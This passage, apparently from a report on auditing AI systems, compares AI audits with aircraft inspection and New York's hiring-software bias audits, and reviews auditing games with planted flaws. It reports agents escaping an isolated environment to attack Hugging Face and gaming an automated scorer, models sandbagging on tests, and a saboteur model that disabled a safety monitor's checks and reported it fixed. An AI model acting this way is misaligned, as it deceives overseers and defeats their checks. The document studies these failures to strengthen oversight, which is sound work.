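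The investigators also ran short of time. On their first visit, the full set of messages arrived late on the last day. On their third visit, they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one for agents evading security checks. Restaurant inspectors who were running late seem to have dropped the less important items first, but an auditor who hasn't read the results can't be sure which results are less important. Fatigue probably also affects people who read transcripts all day, though the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

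Dependence between checkers may be a worse problem for AI auditors than for aircraft inspectors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the transcript reading, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. An auditor can reduce this risk by having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, although models from different companies may miss some of the same problems.

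An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests has a similar weakness. She may find scoring errors, but if the questions don't measure the danger, she will get the same misleading result. For example, a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack a real network. A second check is therefore worth more if it uses a different method.

### Where an AI system is not like a fuselage

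Vadlamani and colleagues point out that much work on AI safety, unlike the search for cracks, still relies on the assumption that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Fairness has more exact definitions, but they can conflict. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for every group. Better detection couldn't have settled the argument, because the two sides had the same data and disagreed about what counted as a defect. An auditor therefore has to agree on definitions before she starts, or at least state which ones she used.

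An AI model can also give different answers to the same request, whereas a crack stays where it is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An auditor who sends 1,000 such requests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. If the public sends a million such requests a day after release, it will happen about 100 times a day. Even if the auditor sees it, the developer may try the same request and get a harmless answer.

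In some ways, software is easier to inspect than an aircraft. A developer can make exact copies of a model, so several auditors can test it separately at the same time without wearing it out or disturbing each other's work. They can also send the same request thousands of times and change one setting at a time. But they can do this only while the developer keeps the model available. OpenAI had shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so METR couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

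The biggest difference between AI systems and other systems that inspectors check is that an AI system may behave differently because someone is testing it. Other machines can do this too if their makers arrange it. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. An AI developer that knows a test is coming could similarly train a model to do well on it, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their tests where the developer can't watch.

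But a model may also react to a test without anyone intending it. The agents at OpenAI knew which set of exercises they were working on and had drawn conclusions from the published paper about it. They put enormous effort into satisfying an automated check that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI hadn't switched one on. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The incident shows that an auditor can't assume a model treats a test like any other task. It doesn't show how often models recognise ordinary safety tests, or how much they change their behaviour when they do.

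One worry is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Decades of trials on inspectors offer little help with this, because a defect such as a cracked rivet doesn't change when someone inspects it. If an auditor suspects sandbagging, running more tests of the same kind may not help, because the model may recognise those too. At AAL-2 she could look for signs of it in the model's internals, which isn't possible with black-box access.

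### When the findings expire

An audit finding can go out of date, as the approval of the Alaska Airlines door plug did. Developers change AI systems much more often than mechanics open door plugs. They retrain models, rewrite the standing instructions, relax filters, connect new tools, and send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

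Even a small change to an AI system can undermine an audit's conclusions. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can't help much with a cyberattack because it doesn't know about recent software weaknesses. If the developer gives it web search a week later, her reason no longer holds, even though the weights haven't changed. The effects of retraining are harder to judge. Training a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers, and nobody can tell whether it has by comparing the old and new weights, so someone has to test the new version.

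A change to the system doesn't always mean repeating the whole audit. If the developer adds web search, the cyberattack tests are no longer valid, but interviews about who can stop a release may still be. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each check by how quickly its subject changes.

| What can change | When to check again |
|---|---|
| Management, safety culture, security practices | Once or twice a year |
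| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Each time one happens |
| Settings, filters, the system's behaviour, how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

The Illinois law follows this pattern only in part. A developer must publish a new report before or when it releases a substantially modified model, but the outside audit remains annual. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. A company that wants to avoid a new report therefore has a reason to call its changes minor, so an auditor should examine a sample of the changes it classed as minor.

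She also needs to know that the audited system is the one people are using. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the answers from the audited system and the one in use. At AAL-1, they might have to take the company's word for it.

An auditor can make her report safer to rely on by stating when its findings expire. For the model in the example, she might write that her findings cover one named version, with web search off and the listed filters on, and that they expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changes any of these. If the developer turns on web search, a customer can see that the cyberattack findings no longer apply, even if the certificate is still on the company's website.

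## Turning requirements into checks on an AI system

Most legal requirements are too general for an auditor to check directly. For example, a rule may require a company to test a model for serious risks before release without specifying which version to test, under what conditions, or what counts as a pass. Someone has to break the rule into checklist items, and each item can leave out something the rule was meant to cover.

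New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so researchers have had time to study the results. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that scores or sorts job applicants, or employees up for promotion, when the output weighs heavily in the employer's decision. Employers can use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the software. A bias audit of this kind is much narrower than a safety audit of an advanced AI model, but anyone who writes the checks faces the same difficulties.

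A bias audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is far below 0.8.

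### Three ways to check one rule

A reviewer could check the annual bias audit in at least three ways.

| | What the reviewer confirms | What could be wrong although she ticks the box |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A bias audit less than a year old exists, and the employer has posted a summary | The auditor used invented data, or data from other employers |
| Process check | The auditor used this employer's own applicants and the version of the software now in use | The calculation doesn't match the way the employer uses the scores |
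| Result check | A second auditor recalculated a sample of the ratios from the original records and got the same answers | Both auditors left out the same applicants, or measured the wrong thing |

The document check has real problems. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 bias audits that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. At least one auditor had used a random-number generator to fill in applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit tends to look fair whatever the software does. The law allows auditors to use invented data when there are too few real records, but only 16 percent of the audit reports did so.

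Pooled data is a more common problem. An auditor may combine records from several employers who use the same software, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Boeing relied on similar evidence for the 737 MAX. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX differed in important ways.

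A process check would catch both the random numbers and the borrowed data, but it can't show that the auditor measured the right thing. For software that gives applicants a score, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

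A reviewer can start a result check by recalculating the selection rates from the numbers already in the report. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate for a group didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Recalculating won't help with applicants who are missing from the table, though, and 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

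A reviewer can work out how much the missing people might matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown sex or race, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, 50 more applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 27 to 60 percent. With the men's rate still at 50 percent, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2.

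On this worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Under either assumption, a second auditor who got the same ratio from the same incomplete records would have confirmed very little.

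### Checking the test conditions

Suppose an AI developer's rules require it to test every new model's hacking ability in an isolated environment before release. For a document check, an auditor would confirm that a test report exists. For a process check, she would confirm that the developer tested the release version and that the environment was isolated.

An inspector shouldn't rely on the test plan to check whether agents are isolated. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face, so someone who ticked "agents isolated" after reading the plan would have been wrong, even if they were honest.

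A better check is to test the isolation from inside. Before the model runs, the auditor can have an ordinary program in the test environment try to contact a computer she controls outside it. She should first try the program on a machine with a normal internet connection, because if the program doesn't work there, its failure to connect from the test environment doesn't show that the environment is isolated. She should repeat the check whenever staff change the setup. But a capable model may find a route that a simple program doesn't, so someone also has to watch the network while the model runs and be able to stop the test.

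A faulty setup can also make a model look safer than it is. If the software the model needs won't start on the test computer, the model will fail every exercise, and the auditor will report that it can't hack. They can guard against this by having a person, or an older model with known results, complete an easy exercise in the same environment.

She can confirm the version by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. If the tested model and the model the developer is about to release have the same fingerprint, their weights are the same. The filters and standing instructions may still differ, so they need their own checklist item.

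### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a search by 155 Cornell University students for the documents that New York's law requires. In late 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some employers had no job open in the city at the time, but the 267 that did had posted only 14 audits.

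The websites don't show whether about 95 percent of these employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its own software is covered. Software is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit.

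An employer may have posted no audit because it doesn't use such software, because it decided the law doesn't apply, or because it is keeping its audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't tell how many of the others should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Through the emails, the researchers also learned of two audit reports they hadn't found, so some of the missing documents were just hard to find.

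The audits that employers posted looked very good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began.

An employer has an obvious reason to hide bad results. The most it can be fined for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Wright and colleagues say the pattern in their data is what we would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but that the data can't prove they were.

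Gerchick and colleagues report that 53 percent of the audits in their larger collection included at least one ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with the Cornell study, whose reports averaged about 30 ratios each, because a few low ratios spread over different reports could leave a large share of reports with at least one.

A document check works only if the reviewer knows who should have the document. She would have trouble knowing whether an AI developer should have a new report if the developer decides for itself which changes to a model are big enough to need one.

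### One violation or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors from the State Comptroller's office then examined the same audits and, in December 2025, reported at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

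This is a re-inspection, in which a second team checks what the first team already checked. If all 17 violations were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6 percent of them. But the two teams may have been looking for different things.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. City staff hadn't used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. If they mainly checked that each company had posted an audit, they would have passed an audit based on random numbers. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, also think the difference suggests gaps in the city's criteria.

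The state and the city probably also had different thresholds for reporting a violation. The state's auditors were listing potential violations to show weaknesses in the city's work. A city official who reports a violation may have to defend a fine against the company's lawyers, so she has reason to wait for stronger evidence. One company can also commit several violations, so the 17 violations may involve fewer than 17 companies. Because some employers replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, two reviewers who visit months apart may read different documents.

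Even with these allowances, one problem among 32 companies seems too few. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the software, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date for 86 percent of the audits they studied. Some of these employers may have given the date elsewhere on their sites, but probably not nearly all of them did.

Estimating the city's miss rate properly would require settling which of the 17 were real and re-examining a sample of the audits both teams had passed. The city declined to investigate all 17, though it may look at some. A future re-inspection would be easier to interpret if both teams used the same written criteria and worked from saved copies of the same pages.

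Neither team could have found the most basic violation, a company that needed an audit but hadn't posted one, because the city took its 32 names from lists of companies with published audits. The lists came from the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The city relied mainly on complaints rather than searching for such companies. In something close to a planted-fault trial, the state's auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it can't conclude much from a low number of complaints if most never reach the department. NASA's analysts made a similar mistake about the shuttle's foam.

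The city accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to look beyond posted documents in its reviews, using methods such as interviews and demonstrations of the software. It refused to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, though they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and could gain from such enforcement. The department has since gained more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, who will help build cases under all the laws the department enforces.

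Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York's experience supports the idea, since people learned how little the city's reviews covered only because the state repeated them. It also suggests that such a body should examine some of the underlying systems, because two reviewers who read the same posted summary can both miss a fault that the summary leaves out.

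### Should AI audits share a checklist?

The best argument for a standard checklist is that it lets people compare audits. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding New York's audits and putting the figures into one table, because employers had posted them in different formats and in different parts of their websites. The team could compare the figures only because the law required every auditor to calculate the same ratio. A fixed list also makes omissions visible. It was possible to count the employers that left out the date of first use because the law required them to include it.

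A standard list is also easier to teach. The Cornell students learned what to look for in an hour. Only 31 percent of the documents they flagged were audits, but the researchers had told them to flag anything that might plausibly be one and then checked each document.

Standardising takes more detail than people writing a checklist may expect. The law defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when they chose the highest rate.

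The main argument against a standard list is that people check only what is on it. New York's law covers race and sex but not age or disability, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered exactly the groups on the law's list. In 2023, the US federal regulator reached its first settlement over bias in hiring software, in a case about a program that rejected all older applicants. An auditor could have applied New York's list to that program correctly and missed the age bias.

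Companies can also prepare for a checklist they have seen in advance. Some of this preparation is useful, such as replacing biased software before the audit. But an employer can also improve its measured results without making the software less biased. Gerchick and colleagues cite a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures. An employer could also avoid the audit altogether by giving the software's score slightly less weight than some other factor.

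Kroll and colleagues go further and count model-focused audits and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They are right to ask whether such audits make anyone safer, and New York's law has produced hardly any evidence that applicants face less discrimination. But the evidence for their remedies, such as senior safety staff and rewards for habitual critics, comes largely from studies of famous disasters, which can't show how often those remedies fail.

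Brundage and colleagues want to combine a standard process with freedom for auditors to choose their methods. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules already let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor who used random numbers had this freedom. Another auditor declared that software had "passed" various standards, in some cases when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result. Giving auditors this much freedom is not much of a safeguard when the employer chooses and pays them.

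For AI systems, it seems sensible to standardise the definitions, the minimum list of items and the format of the report, but not the test material. A developer can know that the auditor will test a model's hacking ability without seeing the exercises in advance. The auditor should be free to add items, but should have to explain in the report why she left any out.

### Faults between the parts

An auditor can check every part of a system correctly and still miss a fault in how the parts work together. Suppose an employer uses one program to sort applications, a second to score a written test and a third to score a video interview. At each stage, women advance at 85 percent of the men's rate, so separate audits of the three programs would each report an impact ratio of 0.85, above the usual threshold of 0.8. But women reach the end of the process at 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent,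 of the men's rate, which is well below the threshold.

Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. They describe software that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the software underestimated how much care they needed. A check on how accurately it handled costs could have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in using cost to measure illness.

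AI auditors seem to give little attention to such faults. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) began with 4,259 search results on AI and auditing and found only 58 documents that dealt with how systems fit together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit or described one in theory rather than applying an existing method. They also cite an earlier count in which over 57 percent of measures for responsible AI examined the model and 3 percent examined the full system.

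These numbers cover only published work, and what auditors do may differ. About a third of the search results were duplicates, and others were about using AI to audit something else, so 58 out of 4,259 isn't the share of AI audits that cover whole systems. The search ended in November 2024, and the number of such documents had been rising every year. Still, anyone who has to design an audit now has too few published worked examples to draw on.

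Aircraft makers have had audits of how components fit together since the 1960s. One principle of these audits is that finding a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. In the hiring example, the auditor would take everyone who applied last year and compare the final job offers as well as the ratio at each stage. For an AI model, she would test the finished product on tasks with many steps, with its filters, web search and other tools connected. A filter that checks one message at a time may work perfectly when tested alone but miss a harmful request spread over ten messages.

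Testing the whole system costs more and depends on more people. Most New York employers lease their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to its inner workings or training data. A test of the whole system can also reveal a problem without showing which part caused it, so the auditor still needs to test the parts separately to find out what to fix.

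## Testing AI auditors with planted faults

AI auditors, like aircraft inspectors, can't tell from their own results how many flaws they missed. Researchers can measure this with an auditing game, a planted-fault trial in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it.

### How an auditing game works

The builders take an ordinary model and choose a flaw, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They train the model on conversations that show the flaw, or on documents that describe it. Models often reveal a planted flaw when asked about it, which would make the audit too easy, so the builders may also train the model not to reveal it. Then they test the model to confirm that the flaw appears when it should.

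The auditors receive the model, a list of permitted tools and a time limit, but nobody tells them what the flaw is. They may only be allowed to chat with the model, or they may also be allowed to search its training data or read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. When time runs out, they write down their conclusions, and a referee compares these with the real flaw and reveals it.

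Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. Their model had a hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the automated scorer that rates a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found this aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one technique that worked, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret.

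With three successes out of four, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent. If the true rate were 19 percent, three or more teams out of four would succeed about one time in 40. If it were just over 99 percent, at least one team would fail about one time in 40. With 30 successes out of 40, the interval would shrink to about 59 to 87 percent.

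Even testing 40 teams would show only how well auditors find this flaw, because every team would be examining the same model.

### Adding sound models

Marks and colleagues did not include sound models as decoys, so their game couldn't measure false calls. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, that could. The builders made five models, of which two sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on some tests and three were sound. They also gave models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

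The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models themselves, they caught the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had called them all sound.

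The game was deliberately hard. In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors' methods mostly worked in 40 person-hours, though the auditors still missed a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The researchers also found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. But an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, may not need to know why it did badly at first.

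Auditors did much better in a game at Anthropic. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five models, three that were trained to sabotage the company's work and two that weren't. When someone asked one of the saboteurs to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. An AI agent tested all five models, and Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results. Within two hours he had classified all five correctly, a result that tossing a coin for each model would produce one time in 32.

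The builders hadn't trained these models to hide their sabotage, which probably explains much of the difference from the British result. Anthropic was also testing its own audit, and Bowman co-wrote the paper, although he didn't know which models were which. The game is good evidence that this audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say they still need to test models that sabotage more subtly and models that recognise an audit.

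### Fourteen flaws and 56 models

Running many games with human auditors is hard, because they can't replay a game once they know the answer and there are few experts to recruit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, which can start afresh every time. They planted each of 14 kinds of flaw in four models trained in different ways. The AI auditor then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

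The AI auditor found the flaw in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the models. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. The tool used another model to write many varied opening texts for the audited model to continue, and returned the results to the auditor.

Success depended heavily on the flaw, as these examples show. The first two rows combine results from all four versions of the flawed model, while the last two each cover one version.

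| Planted flaw | Found by chatting alone | Found with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with summaries of tests by another AI agent |
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with the same kind of summaries |
| Argues against specific laws on AI | 1 of 16 runs | 15 of 16, with another model writing varied texts |
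| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 15 of 16, with a tool that makes the model write users' messages |

The last flaw is hard to find in ordinary conversation because an auditor would have to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. When the AI auditor had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked there, and the auditor followed up on that clue.

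How the builders trained the models affected the AI auditor's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. On average across the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws.

At the end of each run, the AI auditor named ten possible flaws and succeeded if any of them was right. This generous scoring made the auditor look more accurate than it was. All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the auditor had to make its predictions whatever it found, so the test didn't measure how often it would flag a sound model. The results are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how far to trust an AI auditor when it reports a flaw or when it reports none.

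### Comparing people with AI auditors

The game that Marks and colleagues gave to people offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between human and AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent won it 13 percent of the time on its own and 42 percent of the time when researchers pooled the findings of many copies. Three of the four human teams won, but 42 percent is well within the confidence interval for their true success rate, so the results can't show that people were better than the pooled agents. The comparison may also overstate the agents' ability, because their developers used the same game to improve them.

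The AI agents got stuck on early ideas, much as a human inspector may concentrate on the crack he expects. They also lost track of what they had done during long investigations, a weakness people mostly don't share. Newer models may do better at both. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the company has since released much stronger ones.

In the sabotage game, the AI agent was good at finding evidence of sabotage but bad at judging which models were saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman had two hours, which would have given him less than four seconds per transcript even if that was the total for all five models. The agent's notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified sabotage correctly, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman caught the other two by reading some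 of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

An average score can hide evidence of sabotage. Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs of sabotage. If 20 contain blatant sabotage and score 9, and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, almost the same as for a sound model that scored 2 on everything. An auditor who uses such an agent should read the highest-scoring transcripts herself, as well as a random sample of the others in case the agent gave a bad one a low score.

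### When people rely on AI tools

AI tools can suggest tests that people don't think of. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI. One AI helper suggested questions to ask, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. With this help, people's attempts to make the assistant fail succeeded 14.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.0 percent without it. People with AI help also tried a wider range of attacks, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

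Park and colleagues didn't plant the failures, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the shopping assistant's faults people found. The auditors often accepted the AI helpers' verdicts and drafts with little change, which could mean that they agreed or that they didn't check. The helpers and the assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so a helper might accept a faulty answer for the same reason the assistant gave it.

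AI tools can also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read models' answers and tried to describe any hidden flaw. When the instructions forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a sound model had no hidden flaw. A vague, harmless-sounding goal that could apply to most models usually misled it. Sheshadri and colleagues also saw false alarms with a tool that adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the AI auditor wasted time on them. It found the planted flaw in only 22.3 percent of runs with this tool, well below its result from chatting alone.

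More dangerously, people may stop looking for faults when a tool reports nothing. AI auditors seem to do less testing of their own when they have someone else's results. When Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor read summaries of another agent's tests, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. The summaries helped it find some flaws, but it missed others that it would normally have found, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent.

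None of these studies tested whether human auditors do the same, and there is no good evidence on the question. The nearest comparison may be the nurses who double-checked medicines together and gained little from it, but they relied on a colleague rather than a machine.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model has 100 flaws. A tool finds 70 of them, and an auditor working alone would find 60. If she searches just as hard with the tool and finds 60% of the 30 flaws it misses, together they will find 88. If the tool's report makes her half as likely to find those 30 flaws, they will find 79. If she looks only at what the tool flags, they will find at most 70.

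Researchers could measure this by planting some flaws that they know the tool misses, then comparing how often auditors find them with and without its report. Until someone does, it seems sensible to treat the tool like any other second checker and show auditors its findings only after they have recorded their own.

### Are planted flaws realistic?

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Builders usually take a finished model and train it intensively on one flaw, which can leave obvious traces in its activations. An accidental flaw might be spread among everything else the model learned.

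Szablewski and colleagues tested part of this objection. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read activations still worked much better on some models than on others. The tools often did worse when the researchers had built the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards, and they did worse still on models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers. Because the models were very small and the quirks harmless, the results may not carry over to the largest systems, but they make it hard to trust a tool tested on only one kind of planted flaw.

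In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, a model misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would affect a model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped auditors in earlier games did not improve its predictions.

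This is a warning, but the agent's task was different from an auditor's. The agent already knew about the odd behaviour and had to work out what would change it. A tool that is useless for that task could still help an auditor notice a flaw she didn't know about.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that starts sandbagging by itself might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the builders in their study trained models to sandbag directly. Clumsy training can make flaws harder to find too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The builders had trained them to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so an auditor would learn less from it than from a normal model.

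The best answer to the objection is to plant flaws more carefully. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a flawed model keeps its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations look natural on unrelated tasks. They suggest training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending its weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage. They list AuditBench among the collections whose makers reported only how often the flaw appeared. This seems slightly unfair, since Sheshadri and colleagues say they also checked for unintended behaviour and whether the models had become worse at following instructions.

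These checks compare a flawed model with the original. They can't prove that a planted flaw resembles an accidental one, because nobody has a representative collection of accidental flaws. A developer could make the test somewhat more realistic by including older versions of its models whose flaws arose in ordinary training and were found later by staff. This collection would still leave out any flaw that nobody has found, just as the list of cracks on the FAA's retired 737 leaves out any crack that nobody found.

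Auditing methods find some accidental flaws. Anthropic says its auditing agent found 7 out of 10 planted flaws when a person reviewed its results, and also helped uncover unexpected behaviour in its Claude 4 models. This doesn't show how many accidental flaws the agent missed.

Until researchers know more, a bad score is easier to interpret than a good one. There is little reason to trust an auditor to find accidental flaws if she misses obvious planted ones that nobody trained the model to hide. But even if she finds all the planted flaws, she may still miss subtler ones.

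### Designing a fair trial

To learn whether an auditing firm can find serious flaws in models before their release, a regulator could run a trial like the one below.

| Part of the trial | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Plant several kinds, each by more than one training method | Otherwise the firm may do well on only one kind |
| Sound models | Include about as many as flawed ones, and don't tell the auditors how many | Someone who flags everything should fail |
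| Builders | Use people who have no role in the audit and no stake in the result | Auditors who built the flaws would know where to look |
| Time and tools | Fix the hours, access and tools before the trial | Extra time or access could explain a better score |
| Answers | Ask for one verdict on each model, with evidence and a stated confidence | Ten guesses per model would hide false calls |
| Records | Save every test and every transcript the auditors opened | Shows whether they never saw the evidence or saw it and dismissed it |

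Builders should prepare the sound models as carefully as the flawed ones. If they retrain only the flawed models, an auditor may learn to recognise retraining instead of the faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which each of five flawed models has a sound partner trained on the same questions but with only good answers. Some sound models should also have harmless oddities, as in the British game, because real models have them.

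If the firm uses AI tools, the regulator should test the firm's auditors with and without them. Each auditor could use the tools on a randomly chosen half of the models, to reduce the effect of differences between auditors. The regulator should also hold constant the background material that an AI auditor receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes in its full title that what an automated auditor brings out of a model can depend on the context the auditor is given.

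The models must stay secret until the trial is over, and the regulator needs new ones for the next trial. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and descriptions of the flaws, which helps other researchers, but those descriptions may end up in the training data of later AI auditors.

A trial large enough to support strong claims would take a lot of auditors' time. By the calculation used for aircraft inspectors, a firm would have to judge 29 flawed models and 29 sound ones without error to support a claim that it catches 90 percent of flawed models and wrongly flags fewer than 10 percent of sound ones. The British auditors had 32 person-hours for each model in the first part of their main game. At that pace, 58 models would take 1,856 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

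A much smaller trial can expose a poor auditor. If a firm misses all the flaws in five flawed models, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the firm finds fewer than half of similar flaws.

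## Reading a passed audit

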